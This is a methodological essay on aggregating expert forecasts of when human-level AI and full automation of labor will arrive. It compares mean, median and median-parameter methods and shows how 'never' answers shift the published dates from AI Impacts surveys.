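The mean of dates averages the years in which the individual curves reach a given probability. If one person's curve never reaches it, that person's date is infinite and so is the average. The group curve therefore can't rise above the lowest individual ceiling, and one respondent who is certain of "never" keeps the group curve at 0%. The analyst can substitute a stand-in date, but the average then depends on the stand-in, as it did with the raw answers.

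Averaging dates is a doubtful method even when everyone gives a date. Suppose one forecaster is confident that HLMI will arrive around 2040 and another is confident that it will arrive around 2100. The mean of their dates is about 2070, which both consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead puts half of the probability around each date. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) illustrates this with two bell-shaped forecasts. The problem is worse when a respondent says "never", because no year is halfway between 2040 and "never".

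Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages the curves along a slanted line, between horizontal and vertical. With any slant, a single sceptic's low ceiling no longer caps the combined curve. A slanted line meets all the curves within a fixed number of years, so a line far enough in the future meets each curve after it has levelled off. The average height of the points where they meet is then the average ceiling, as it is with the mean of probabilities.

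The geometric mean of odds is a vertical method that gives more weight to extreme answers than the ordinary mean does. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two pairs of forecasts. For 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean is only slightly lower, at 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.0%.

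This sensitivity is attractive if people who give extreme answers have good reasons for them, but the method fails at 0% and 100%. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the product zero, and a single answer of exactly 100% makes it infinite. If a group contains both, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

Many respondents to the 2023 ESPAI typed 0% or 100%. Fitted curves also cause problems, because in nearly every year many of them are too close to 0 or 1 for the software to distinguish them from those values. Computers can store a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸, but they round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. An extreme optimist can therefore force the group forecast to 100%, while an equally extreme sceptic cannot force it to 0%.

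One repair is to *winsorize* the answers, which means replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. These are the results for the five respondents at three cut-offs:

| Lowest and highest values allowed | By 2100 | In the far future |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 69% | 79% |
| 1% and 99% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 69% | 98% |

In 2100 the cut-off makes no difference, because the respondent at 0% and the one at 100% cancel out. In the far future there are four optimists and one sceptic, so the cut-off determines how much the sceptic lowers the combined probability. Adamczewski rejects the method for headline results because the choice of cut-off is so subjective. When he tried it on the 2023 data, a cut-off of about 10% and 90% gave roughly the same curves as the ordinary mean of probabilities. He considers that cut-off extreme, since half of the respondents had to give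 dates for those two probabilities.

### Why both medians give the same curve

Taking the median probability at each date produces the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. Adamczewski relied on this but wrote that he had neither found nor attempted a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. Taylor and Meng extended the result to medians taken at any angle, for an odd number of curves.

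The proof is short. Let *d*ᵢ(*p*) be the first date at which respondent *i*'s curve reaches the probability *p*, or infinity if it never does. Then

*F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p* exactly when *d*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t*

For example, a curve is at 50% or more in 2060 if and only if its 50% date is 2060 or earlier. With an odd number of respondents, one of them is always in the middle.

1. The group's median probability in year *t* is at least *p* exactly when a majority of respondents have *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p*.
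2. The group's median date for *p* is *t* or earlier exactly when a majority of respondents have *d*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t*.
3. By the equivalence above, these majorities consist of the same people, so both conditions hold or both fail.

The median of probabilities has therefore reached *p* by year *t* if and only if the median date for *p* is *t* or earlier. This is true for every year and every probability, so the two curves are identical.

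"Never" needs no special treatment in this argument, because an infinite date comes last in the order. The argument doesn't work for means, which depend on more than the order. The result also implies that if "never" counts as the latest answer, the median answer to a fixed-probabilities question is a point on the median curve of the people who answered it, as long as their curves pass through their answers.

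The first exception is a group with an even number of people, where the usual median is the average of the middle two values. In the ten-person panel from the first section, the middle two dates for a 50% chance are 2050 and 2060, so the median date is 2055. The median of the probabilities also crosses 50% between 2050 and 2060, but the exact year depends on the shapes of the curves.

The gap is usually tiny among several hundred respondents, because the middle two curves are close together, but it can be large in a small group. Suppose one of two respondents is sure that HLMI will arrive by 2050 and the other is sure it never will. The median of their probabilities is 50% from 2050 onward, but the median of their dates for reaching any given probability is infinite. An analyst can avoid this mismatch by always taking the lower of the middle two probabilities and the later of the middle two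 dates. The proof then also works for groups with an even number of respondents.

The other exception is a curve with a flat stretch. A curve that stays at exactly 50% from 2060 to 2090 has many possible 50% dates. The proof uses the first one, and software that uses a later one can produce a different median. When Taylor and Meng combine forecasts horizontally, they avoid the problem by assuming that every curve keeps rising. Curves that level off to leave some probability for "never" break that assumption, so an analyst who takes medians of dates from them should state the first-date rule.

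### Mean and median in the 2023 survey

Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results with the published method, which averages the probabilities from gamma curves, and set them beside a curve of his own:

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

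His date for a 50% chance of FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

His own curve differs from the other two in using the median, replacing gamma curves with his flexible ones, and pooling the two questions with equal weight. The median alone therefore does not explain the 26-year gap between 2047 and 2073 or the 37-year gap between 2073 and 2110.

The table can still be used to estimate part of the median's effect. If Adamczewski had pooled the questions with a mean instead of a median, the pooled curve would lie halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves in every year. In 2103 the HLMI curve is below 80% and the FAOL curve is below 50%, so their average is below 65%, while his curve is at 80%. The flexible fits barely change the group's curve, so most of this gap of at least 15 points must come from the median.

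At the early end, the median gives a lower probability than the average. In 2048 the HLMI curve is just above 50% and the FAOL curve is between 10% and 20%, so their average is roughly 30% to 36%, while Adamczewski's curve is at 20%. The median thus makes early arrival look less likely and late arrival more likely, so the pooled forecast looks more certain about the timing.

He found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) when he changed only the aggregation rule and kept the gamma curves. In all six cases the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it.

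For FAOL, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a few give high ones, which pull the mean above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. By 2200, the median is above the mean. For 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived, but a sizable minority give lower probabilities, which still pull the mean down. The HLMI answers are less lopsided and never split so sharply.

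A split like this makes the median unstable. Suppose 51 respondents put the chance of FAOL by 2100 at 5% and 50 put it at 95%. The median is 5%. If one respondent switches from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises by less than one percentage point. Some real answers fall between the two clusters, so the actual curve wouldn't jump this far. But when opinion is this divided, dropping or keeping a few "never" answers can move the median more than the mean, even though the median is usually considered more robust.

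The mean has its own weakness at distant dates. Its 80% date for FAOL, 2843, is 770 years after the last horizon in the fixed-years question. In *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, Tidwell (2017) warns that when an event happens long after the last date forecasters considered, a fitted forecast reflects the model's assumptions more than their judgments. The 2843 date depends heavily on how quickly gamma curves rise in centuries that half of the respondents were never asked about. If the curves had ceilings that averaged below 80%, the mean would never reach 80%.

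### The median-parameters method

Zhang and colleagues used a third rule in their 2019 survey. Their group forecast is the gamma curve whose shape and scale are the medians of the individual shapes and scales. Their published analysis plan had specified the mean of probabilities, which they kept as a check. They switched because they considered the new method more accurate, simpler to compute, less sensitive to outliers and less likely to pull the group toward middling probabilities.

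Taking the median of the curves' parameters removes "never" more completely than any other rule in use. The group's curve is itself a gamma curve, so it would eventually reach 100% even if every respondent answered "never". Under ordinary median aggregation, a majority whose curves level off below 100% can lower the group's ceiling.

Taking the two medians separately can also combine one person's shape with another person's scale:

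| | Shape | Scale | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1 | 30 years | 21 years away |
| Respondent B | 3 | 40 years | 107 years away |
| Respondent C | 10 | 5 years | 48 years away |
| Group, median parameters | 3 | 30 years | 80 years away |

The middle respondent expects a 50% chance after 48 years, but the group's curve takes 80, because it has B's shape and A's scale.

In the 2019 data this hardly affected the headline result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, which was close to the date from the mean of probabilities. The median-parameters curve was still steeper than the mean-of-probabilities curve, partly because respondents disagreed. The mean of probabilities spreads out to reflect both each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. The median-parameters curve has roughly the spread of a typical individual's curve, so it largely leaves out the disagreement.

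The choice of rule can still matter when analysts look for small changes over time. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities in the 2016 survey and found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same answers using median parameters, they got 2058. The 2019 survey, analysed the same way, gave 2060. The forecast therefore moved two years later when both surveys were analysed with one method, but comparing 2060 with the original 2061 would suggest that it had moved a year earlier.

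Neither shift means much, because the 2016 and 2019 curves did not differ significantly and the main 2019 sample saw an easier definition, under which machines need to do only "almost all" economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents using the old definition. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this change wasn't statistically significant either.

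### The case for each rule

The main argument for the mean of probabilities is that it represents all opinion, because every respondent has the same weight in every year. The result is the probability we would expect from a respondent picked at random. The mean also makes subgroups easy to combine. If two equal halves of a sample have mean probabilities of 40% and 60% in some year, the mean for the whole sample is 50%. The median of the whole sample can't be calculated from the medians of its halves, which makes medians inconvenient when a survey splits its sample between two versions of a question.

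A common objection to averaging, which Gneiting and Ranjan make in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), is that the combined forecast is too wide when each expert's range of uncertainty is about right. If the experts are overconfident, however, the extra width can be a useful correction. The many answers of 0% and 100% in ESPAI suggest that some respondents are overconfident, which favors the mean. But the correction is crude, because its size depends on how much the respondents happen to disagree.

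*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) identifies another distortion. Someone whose considered view is 98% can err upward by only two points but downward by much more, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. The median is not affected in this way. The second reason applies to both the average and the median. Each forecaster knows only part of the group's evidence and therefore gives a more moderate probability. The paper therefore recommends moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

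Such an adjustment would shrink a group's never mass. For instance, squaring the odds raises a ceiling of 80% (4 to 1) to about 94% (16 to 1), which cuts the never mass from 20% to about 6%. That is reasonable if the doubt came from careless answers or from forecasters who were each slightly underconfident, but it is harder to defend if one respondent in five has studied the question and concluded that HLMI is impossible.

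The value of the median's resistance to outliers depends on whether "never" answers are mistakes or considered views. One respondent who misreads the question has little effect on a median, and it hardly matters how the analyst fits a curve to a stray "never" as long as the curve stays in the lower half. But the median limits the influence of a considered minority view in the same way. Trimming the mean has a similar effect. Taylor and Meng trim by removing the forecasts with the earliest and latest mean values. Any curve that gives "never" some probability has an infinite mean, so the sceptics' forecasts would be among the first removed.

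Forecasting studies give the median some support. Hora and colleagues found that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same news, so their forecasts are not independent, and nobody knows how well calibrated they are about HLMI.

Taylor and Meng compared the rules on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The table gives each rule's accuracy relative to the mean of probabilities. Here, the horizontal mean averages numbers of deaths instead of dates.

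| Rule | Average over all 52 series | National series only |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal mean | 5.0% worse | 5.5% better |
| Median | 1.9% better | 3.7% better |
| Mean of probabilities after trimming both ends | 2.8% better | 5.6% better |

The median did slightly better than the mean on both measures. The horizontal mean did better on the national series and worse on the average, and earlier studies that Taylor and Meng review also reach different conclusions about whether to average vertically or horizontally. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) found that most of the aggregation methods they compared were similar in accuracy, and that most did better than a simple average or median. Methods that use past results have an advantage in such comparisons, but there are no past arrivals of HLMI for them to use.

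Tidwell's study, which Zhang and colleagues cite for the accuracy of median parameters, supports the method less directly than the citation suggests. Tidwell found that the best model for group forecasts was a mixture of the individual distributions. A mixture is a weighted average of curves, so it is closer to the mean of probabilities than to median parameters. This doesn't rule out that median parameters also beat a plain mean.

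The Covid comparison can't settle how to treat "never" answers. Every week has a death count, so no forecaster could answer "never", and the researchers could score every forecast within a month. A rule that handles ordinary disagreement well under those conditions may still wrongly discard a minority who doubt that the event will happen at all.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and he chose it only because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities at each year or years at each probability. He is far more confident that it helps to show the range of individual curves around the group's curve. In his pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

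A band like this shows a large sceptical minority that the median hides. If more than a quarter of respondents were certain of "never", the lower edge of the band would stay at 0% forever. But if only one in five were certain, the lower edge would eventually rise to 100% along with the median, so the chart would still need a note giving the share of respondents who said "never".

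## How far the treatment of "never" moves published forecasts

A small share of respondents who are certain of "never" barely changes a group's 50% date, but it can delay the 90% date by a century or remove it. To see why, call the share of these sceptics *q* and everyone else the dated group. Under the mean of probabilities, the whole group's curve is the dated group's curve multiplied by 1 − *q*. The whole group therefore reaches a probability *p* when the dated group reaches

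*p* / (1 − *q*)

For the 50% date, this is the 0.5/(1 − *q*) rule again. The table shows where each of the whole group's dates falls on the dated group's curve.

| Share certain of "never" | 10% date | 50% date | 80% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11th percentile | 53rd percentile | 84th percentile | 95th percentile |
| 10% | 11th percentile | 56th percentile | 89th percentile | none |
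| 20% | 13th percentile | 63rd percentile | none | none |
| 40% | 17th percentile | 83rd percentile | none | none |

If 10% of the group are certain of "never", the average can reach 90% only when everyone else is at 100%. Gamma curves approach 100% but don't reach it, so the average has no 90% date.

The treatment of "never" moves late dates more than early ones, for two reasons. The shift in percentile points is *p* × *q*/(1 − *q*), where *p* is the date's percentile and *q* is the share of "never" answers, so it is nine times as large for the 90% date as for the 10% date. The cumulative probability curve is also flatter at late dates, so each percentile point covers more years.

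### The same shares in years

The 2023 ESPAI curve for HLMI can stand in for a group in which everyone gives a date, because every gamma curve in it rises to 100%. It reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and Adamczewski's recalculation puts 80% in 2110. The 90% date, 2186, comes from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated January 2024). The other dates below are estimates, interpolated between the published points on logarithmic scales.

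| Share of sceptics added | 10% date | 50% date | 80% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2027 | 2047 | 2110 | 2186 |
| 5% | 2027 | 2049 | 2132 | about 2300 |
| 10% | 2027 | 2053 | 2172 | none |
| 20% | 2028 | 2062 | none | none |
| 40% | 2030 | 2126 | none | none |

Adding 5% who are certain of "never" makes the 50% date two years later, the 80% date 22 years later and the 90% date more than a century later. The figure of 2300 is the least certain, since it depends on the curve continuing in the same way beyond its last published point. The 10% date hardly moves even when 40% of the group are certain of "never".

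In 2023, an estimated 0.5% of the people who got the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI typed "never". If 0.5% of the whole group had been certain of "never", the 50% date would have moved by about three months and the 90% date by about seven years. These figures overstate the effect, because the people who typed "never" apparently did so only at the 90% question.

### Doubt that is already in the answers

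Many people who name dates also give "never" some probability. Their doubt doesn't call for a further correction to the 50% date, because anyone who names a year for a 50% chance, or gives a 50% chance within 40 years, should already have allowed for it. The doubt matters after the respondent's last point, where the gamma curve fills in the remaining probabilities.

That undescribed part is large for HLMI in 2023. In the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, the average never mass could be as high as 10.2%, by the limits worked out earlier. In the fixed-years half, Adamczewski gives a mean probability of 54.6% at 40 years, the longest horizon, so the average never mass could be as high as 45.4%. Across both halves, it could be as high as about 27%, which would cap the group's curve at 73%.

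The true figure is probably well below this limit, since many people who gave a low probability at 40 years must have expected HLMI later. But the answers don't guarantee that the group's probability ever reaches 80% or 90%. The dates of 2110 and 2186 depend on the assumption that every respondent's curve rises to 100%, while 2047 depends on it much less.

### Surveys side by side

AI Impacts has a table of 20 surveys that lists the number and type of participants and, where a survey asked for them, the dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The table has no column for "never" answers. The 50% dates run from 2035 to 2074, a range of 39 years. The 90% dates run from 2060, for the non-experts in Walsh's survey, to 2288, for the 2022 ESPAI, a range of 228 years.

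The Müller and Bostrom poll of 2012–13 has a median of 2075 for a 90% chance, which is 213 years earlier than the 2022 ESPAI date and 111 years earlier than the 2023 one. The poll left out "never" answers and ESPAI kept them in, but this difference does not necessarily explain the gap.

Dropping the "never" answers probably made the poll's median about 25 years earlier. With the 28 "never" answers included, the median is at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which had a median of 2075 and a mean of 2183. A lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times with a few very large values, can match both figures and puts the 60th percentile at around 2100. Its standard deviation is about 430 years, reasonably close to the 396 that Müller and Bostrom reported.

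Most of the rest comes from how the surveys combined their answers. The poll took the median of the years that people named, while ESPAI averaged fitted curves and read off the year when the average reached 90%. Adamczewski's table of raw answers makes it possible to apply something close to the poll's method to the 2023 ESPAI:

| Survey and method | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 poll, median without "never" | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
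| 2012–13 poll, median with "never" as the latest answer | about 2022 | about 2040 | about 2100 |
| ESPAI 2023, median fixed-probabilities answer | 2028 | 2043 | 2073 |
| ESPAI 2023, published curve | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |
| ESPAI 2022, published curve | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |

The median answer in 2023 was 50 years for a 90% chance of HLMI, which gives 2073. The published curve, which averages respondents' probabilities, reaches 90% in 2186, 113 years later. The two methods differ by only four years at 50% and one year at 10%. The average reaches 90% only when nearly everyone is close to certain, so a minority who expect HLMI very late can delay that date by decades. The published curve also includes the half of the sample who got the fixed-years question and tended to give later forecasts.

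Using medians for both surveys gives 90% dates of 2075 and 2073, which reduces the gap from 111 years to two. Including "never" answers for both reverses the gap, giving 2073 for ESPAI and about 2100 for the poll.

If the analyst averages curves that can level off below 100%, the poll may have no 90% date. Its average probability of "never" is between 4% and 18%, and the averaged curve cannot reach 90% if that probability is above 10%.

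### Why the gap has no clean explanation

Even with one method throughout, the two surveys would differ in whom they asked. AI Impacts splits the 2012–13 poll into its four groups:

| Group | People | Response rate | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| Most cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2040 | 2075 |
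| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |

The 90% dates from the AGI conferences and the Greek association differ by 28 years, slightly more than the estimated effect of dropping "never". AI Impacts warns that people who work on AGI are likely to be unusually optimistic about it, and they made up 42% of the poll's respondents. ESPAI invited authors from major AI conferences, and 15% to 17% of those invited took part in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

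The row for the most cited researchers may be a mistaken copy of the overall results, because its three medians (2022, 2040 and 2075) are identical to those for all 170 respondents.

ESPAI also used a stricter definition of HLMI, which should produce later dates and more "never" answers. A decade of AI progress between the surveys probably had the opposite effect. The published figures can't be used to separate these effects from each other or from the effect of the change in sample.

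An analyst with the raw answers could process both surveys the same way. This would remove the differences caused by the treatment of "never" answers and the aggregation method, but not those caused by sample, definition and year.

Some entries in the AI Impacts table aren't comparable even in form. For the AI@50 vote, the table lists a median of more than 50 years, followed by "2056" in brackets. That year is a lower limit, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast.

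### When the share of "never" changes

A change in the share of "never" answers can also distort comparisons between two waves of the same survey. Suppose 20% of respondents are certain of "never" in the first wave and 5% in the second, and the combined forecast of those who give dates matches the 2023 HLMI curve in both waves. The 50% date for all respondents moves from 2062 to 2049, while the 50% date for those who give dates stays at 2047. A report that left out "never" answers would show no change, although respondents as a whole had become much less sceptical.

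This assumes that people who switch from "never" to a date give the same spread of dates as everyone else. If they all name late dates instead, the 50% date among those who give dates moves later even though fewer people are answering "never".

The 13-year shift in this example happens to match the real one between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI results for HLMI, which moved from 2060 to 2047. A fall in the share of "never" is an unlikely explanation for the real shift, because it would leave the 10% date almost unchanged and move the later dates by a much larger proportion. The actual waits all shrank by roughly the same proportion:

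| Probability of HLMI | Wait in the 2022 survey | Wait in the 2023 survey | 2023 wait as a share of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 4 years | 57% |
| 50% | 38 years | 24 years | 63% |
| 90% | 266 years | 163 years | 61% |

The 10% figures are too small to give a precise ratio, since rounding by one year changes it a lot. But the pattern suggests that respondents in 2023 expected HLMI sooner at every probability level. The 90% date moved by 102 years between surveys a year apart, so quoting a late date alone can be misleading.

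### Larger influences on the 2023 results

In ESPAI, the form of the question affected the 50% date more than any plausible treatment of "never" would. Grace and colleagues report a wait for HLMI of 17 years with the fixed-probabilities question and 34 years with the fixed-years question, which correspond to 2040 and 2057. Adding sceptics to the fixed-probabilities group would produce the same delay only if about a quarter of the enlarged group were certain of "never", assuming the original group's curve has roughly the same shape as the combined one.

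The choice between asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) moved the forecast even more. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 77 years in 2016.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Respondents answered questions about specific occupations before the one about FAOL, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that some respondents considered whether AI would actually be adopted, despite being told to consider only feasibility, or counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks.

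Extra doubt about whether FAOL will ever happen could explain part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but not all of it. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The HLMI curve is at about 81% in 2116, so lowering it to 50% in that year would require a probability of about 39% for "never". The lowered curve would still reach 10% by about 2029, whereas the published FAOL curve doesn't reach 10% until 2037. Respondents must therefore also have expected FAOL to take longer if it does happen.

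Changes to the code and data cleaning had a much smaller effect on HLMI. They moved the 2022 survey's forecast by one year, from the 2059 that AI Impacts first reported to 2060. That shift would include the effect of any change in how the researchers coded "never".

The table lists these differences by size. The rows about sceptics are the hypothetical cases above, and the others are survey results.

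| Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| 2022 HLMI result, before and after changes to code and cleaning | 1 year |
| 2023 HLMI result, with 5% sceptics added | 2 years |
| 2023 HLMI result, with 10% sceptics added | 6 years |
| HLMI, undergraduate study in Asia or elsewhere | 11 years |
| HLMI, 2022 or 2023 survey | 13 years |
| 2023 HLMI result, with 20% sceptics added | 15 years |
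| HLMI, fixed-probabilities or fixed-years question | 17 years |
| 2023 result, HLMI or FAOL | 69 years |
| 2023 HLMI result, with 40% sceptics added | 79 years |

When the share of "never" answers is as low as in ESPAI, an analyst who wants a 50% date can reasonably consider the choice between the HLMI and FAOL questions before the treatment of "never". The treatment of "never" matters as much as that choice when the share is as high as the 41% at AI@50.

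People who cite the survey also choose between its HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2024 preprint and found seven that reported a date for either one. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both.

### ESPAI after 2023

Grace published her FAQ on 31 October 2025, before the results of the 2024 ESPAI were out, and she did not describe how the new analysis would treat "never". Adamczewski's reanalysis from December 2024 and the journal article by Grace and colleagues from October 2025 both use the older data, and neither models "never" as a separate probability.

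Adamczewski reports that AI Impacts plans to use his code for future surveys. The code offers several curve families and aggregation methods, so the next survey's headline forecast could change even if respondents' views stay the same. Comparing it fairly with the 2023 forecast would require processing both sets of answers with the same settings and knowing how many "never" answers each survey received.

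*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2023 figure, 2047, as the survey's "median estimate" for a 50% chance of HLMI. The description is easy to misread, because 2047 is the year when the average probability reaches 50%. The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 2043.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected too little progress, and superforecasters even less. Respondents who have seen this progress may give earlier dates, answer "never" less often, or both. Readers of a new survey can tell these changes apart only if it reports the "never" answers separately from the dates.
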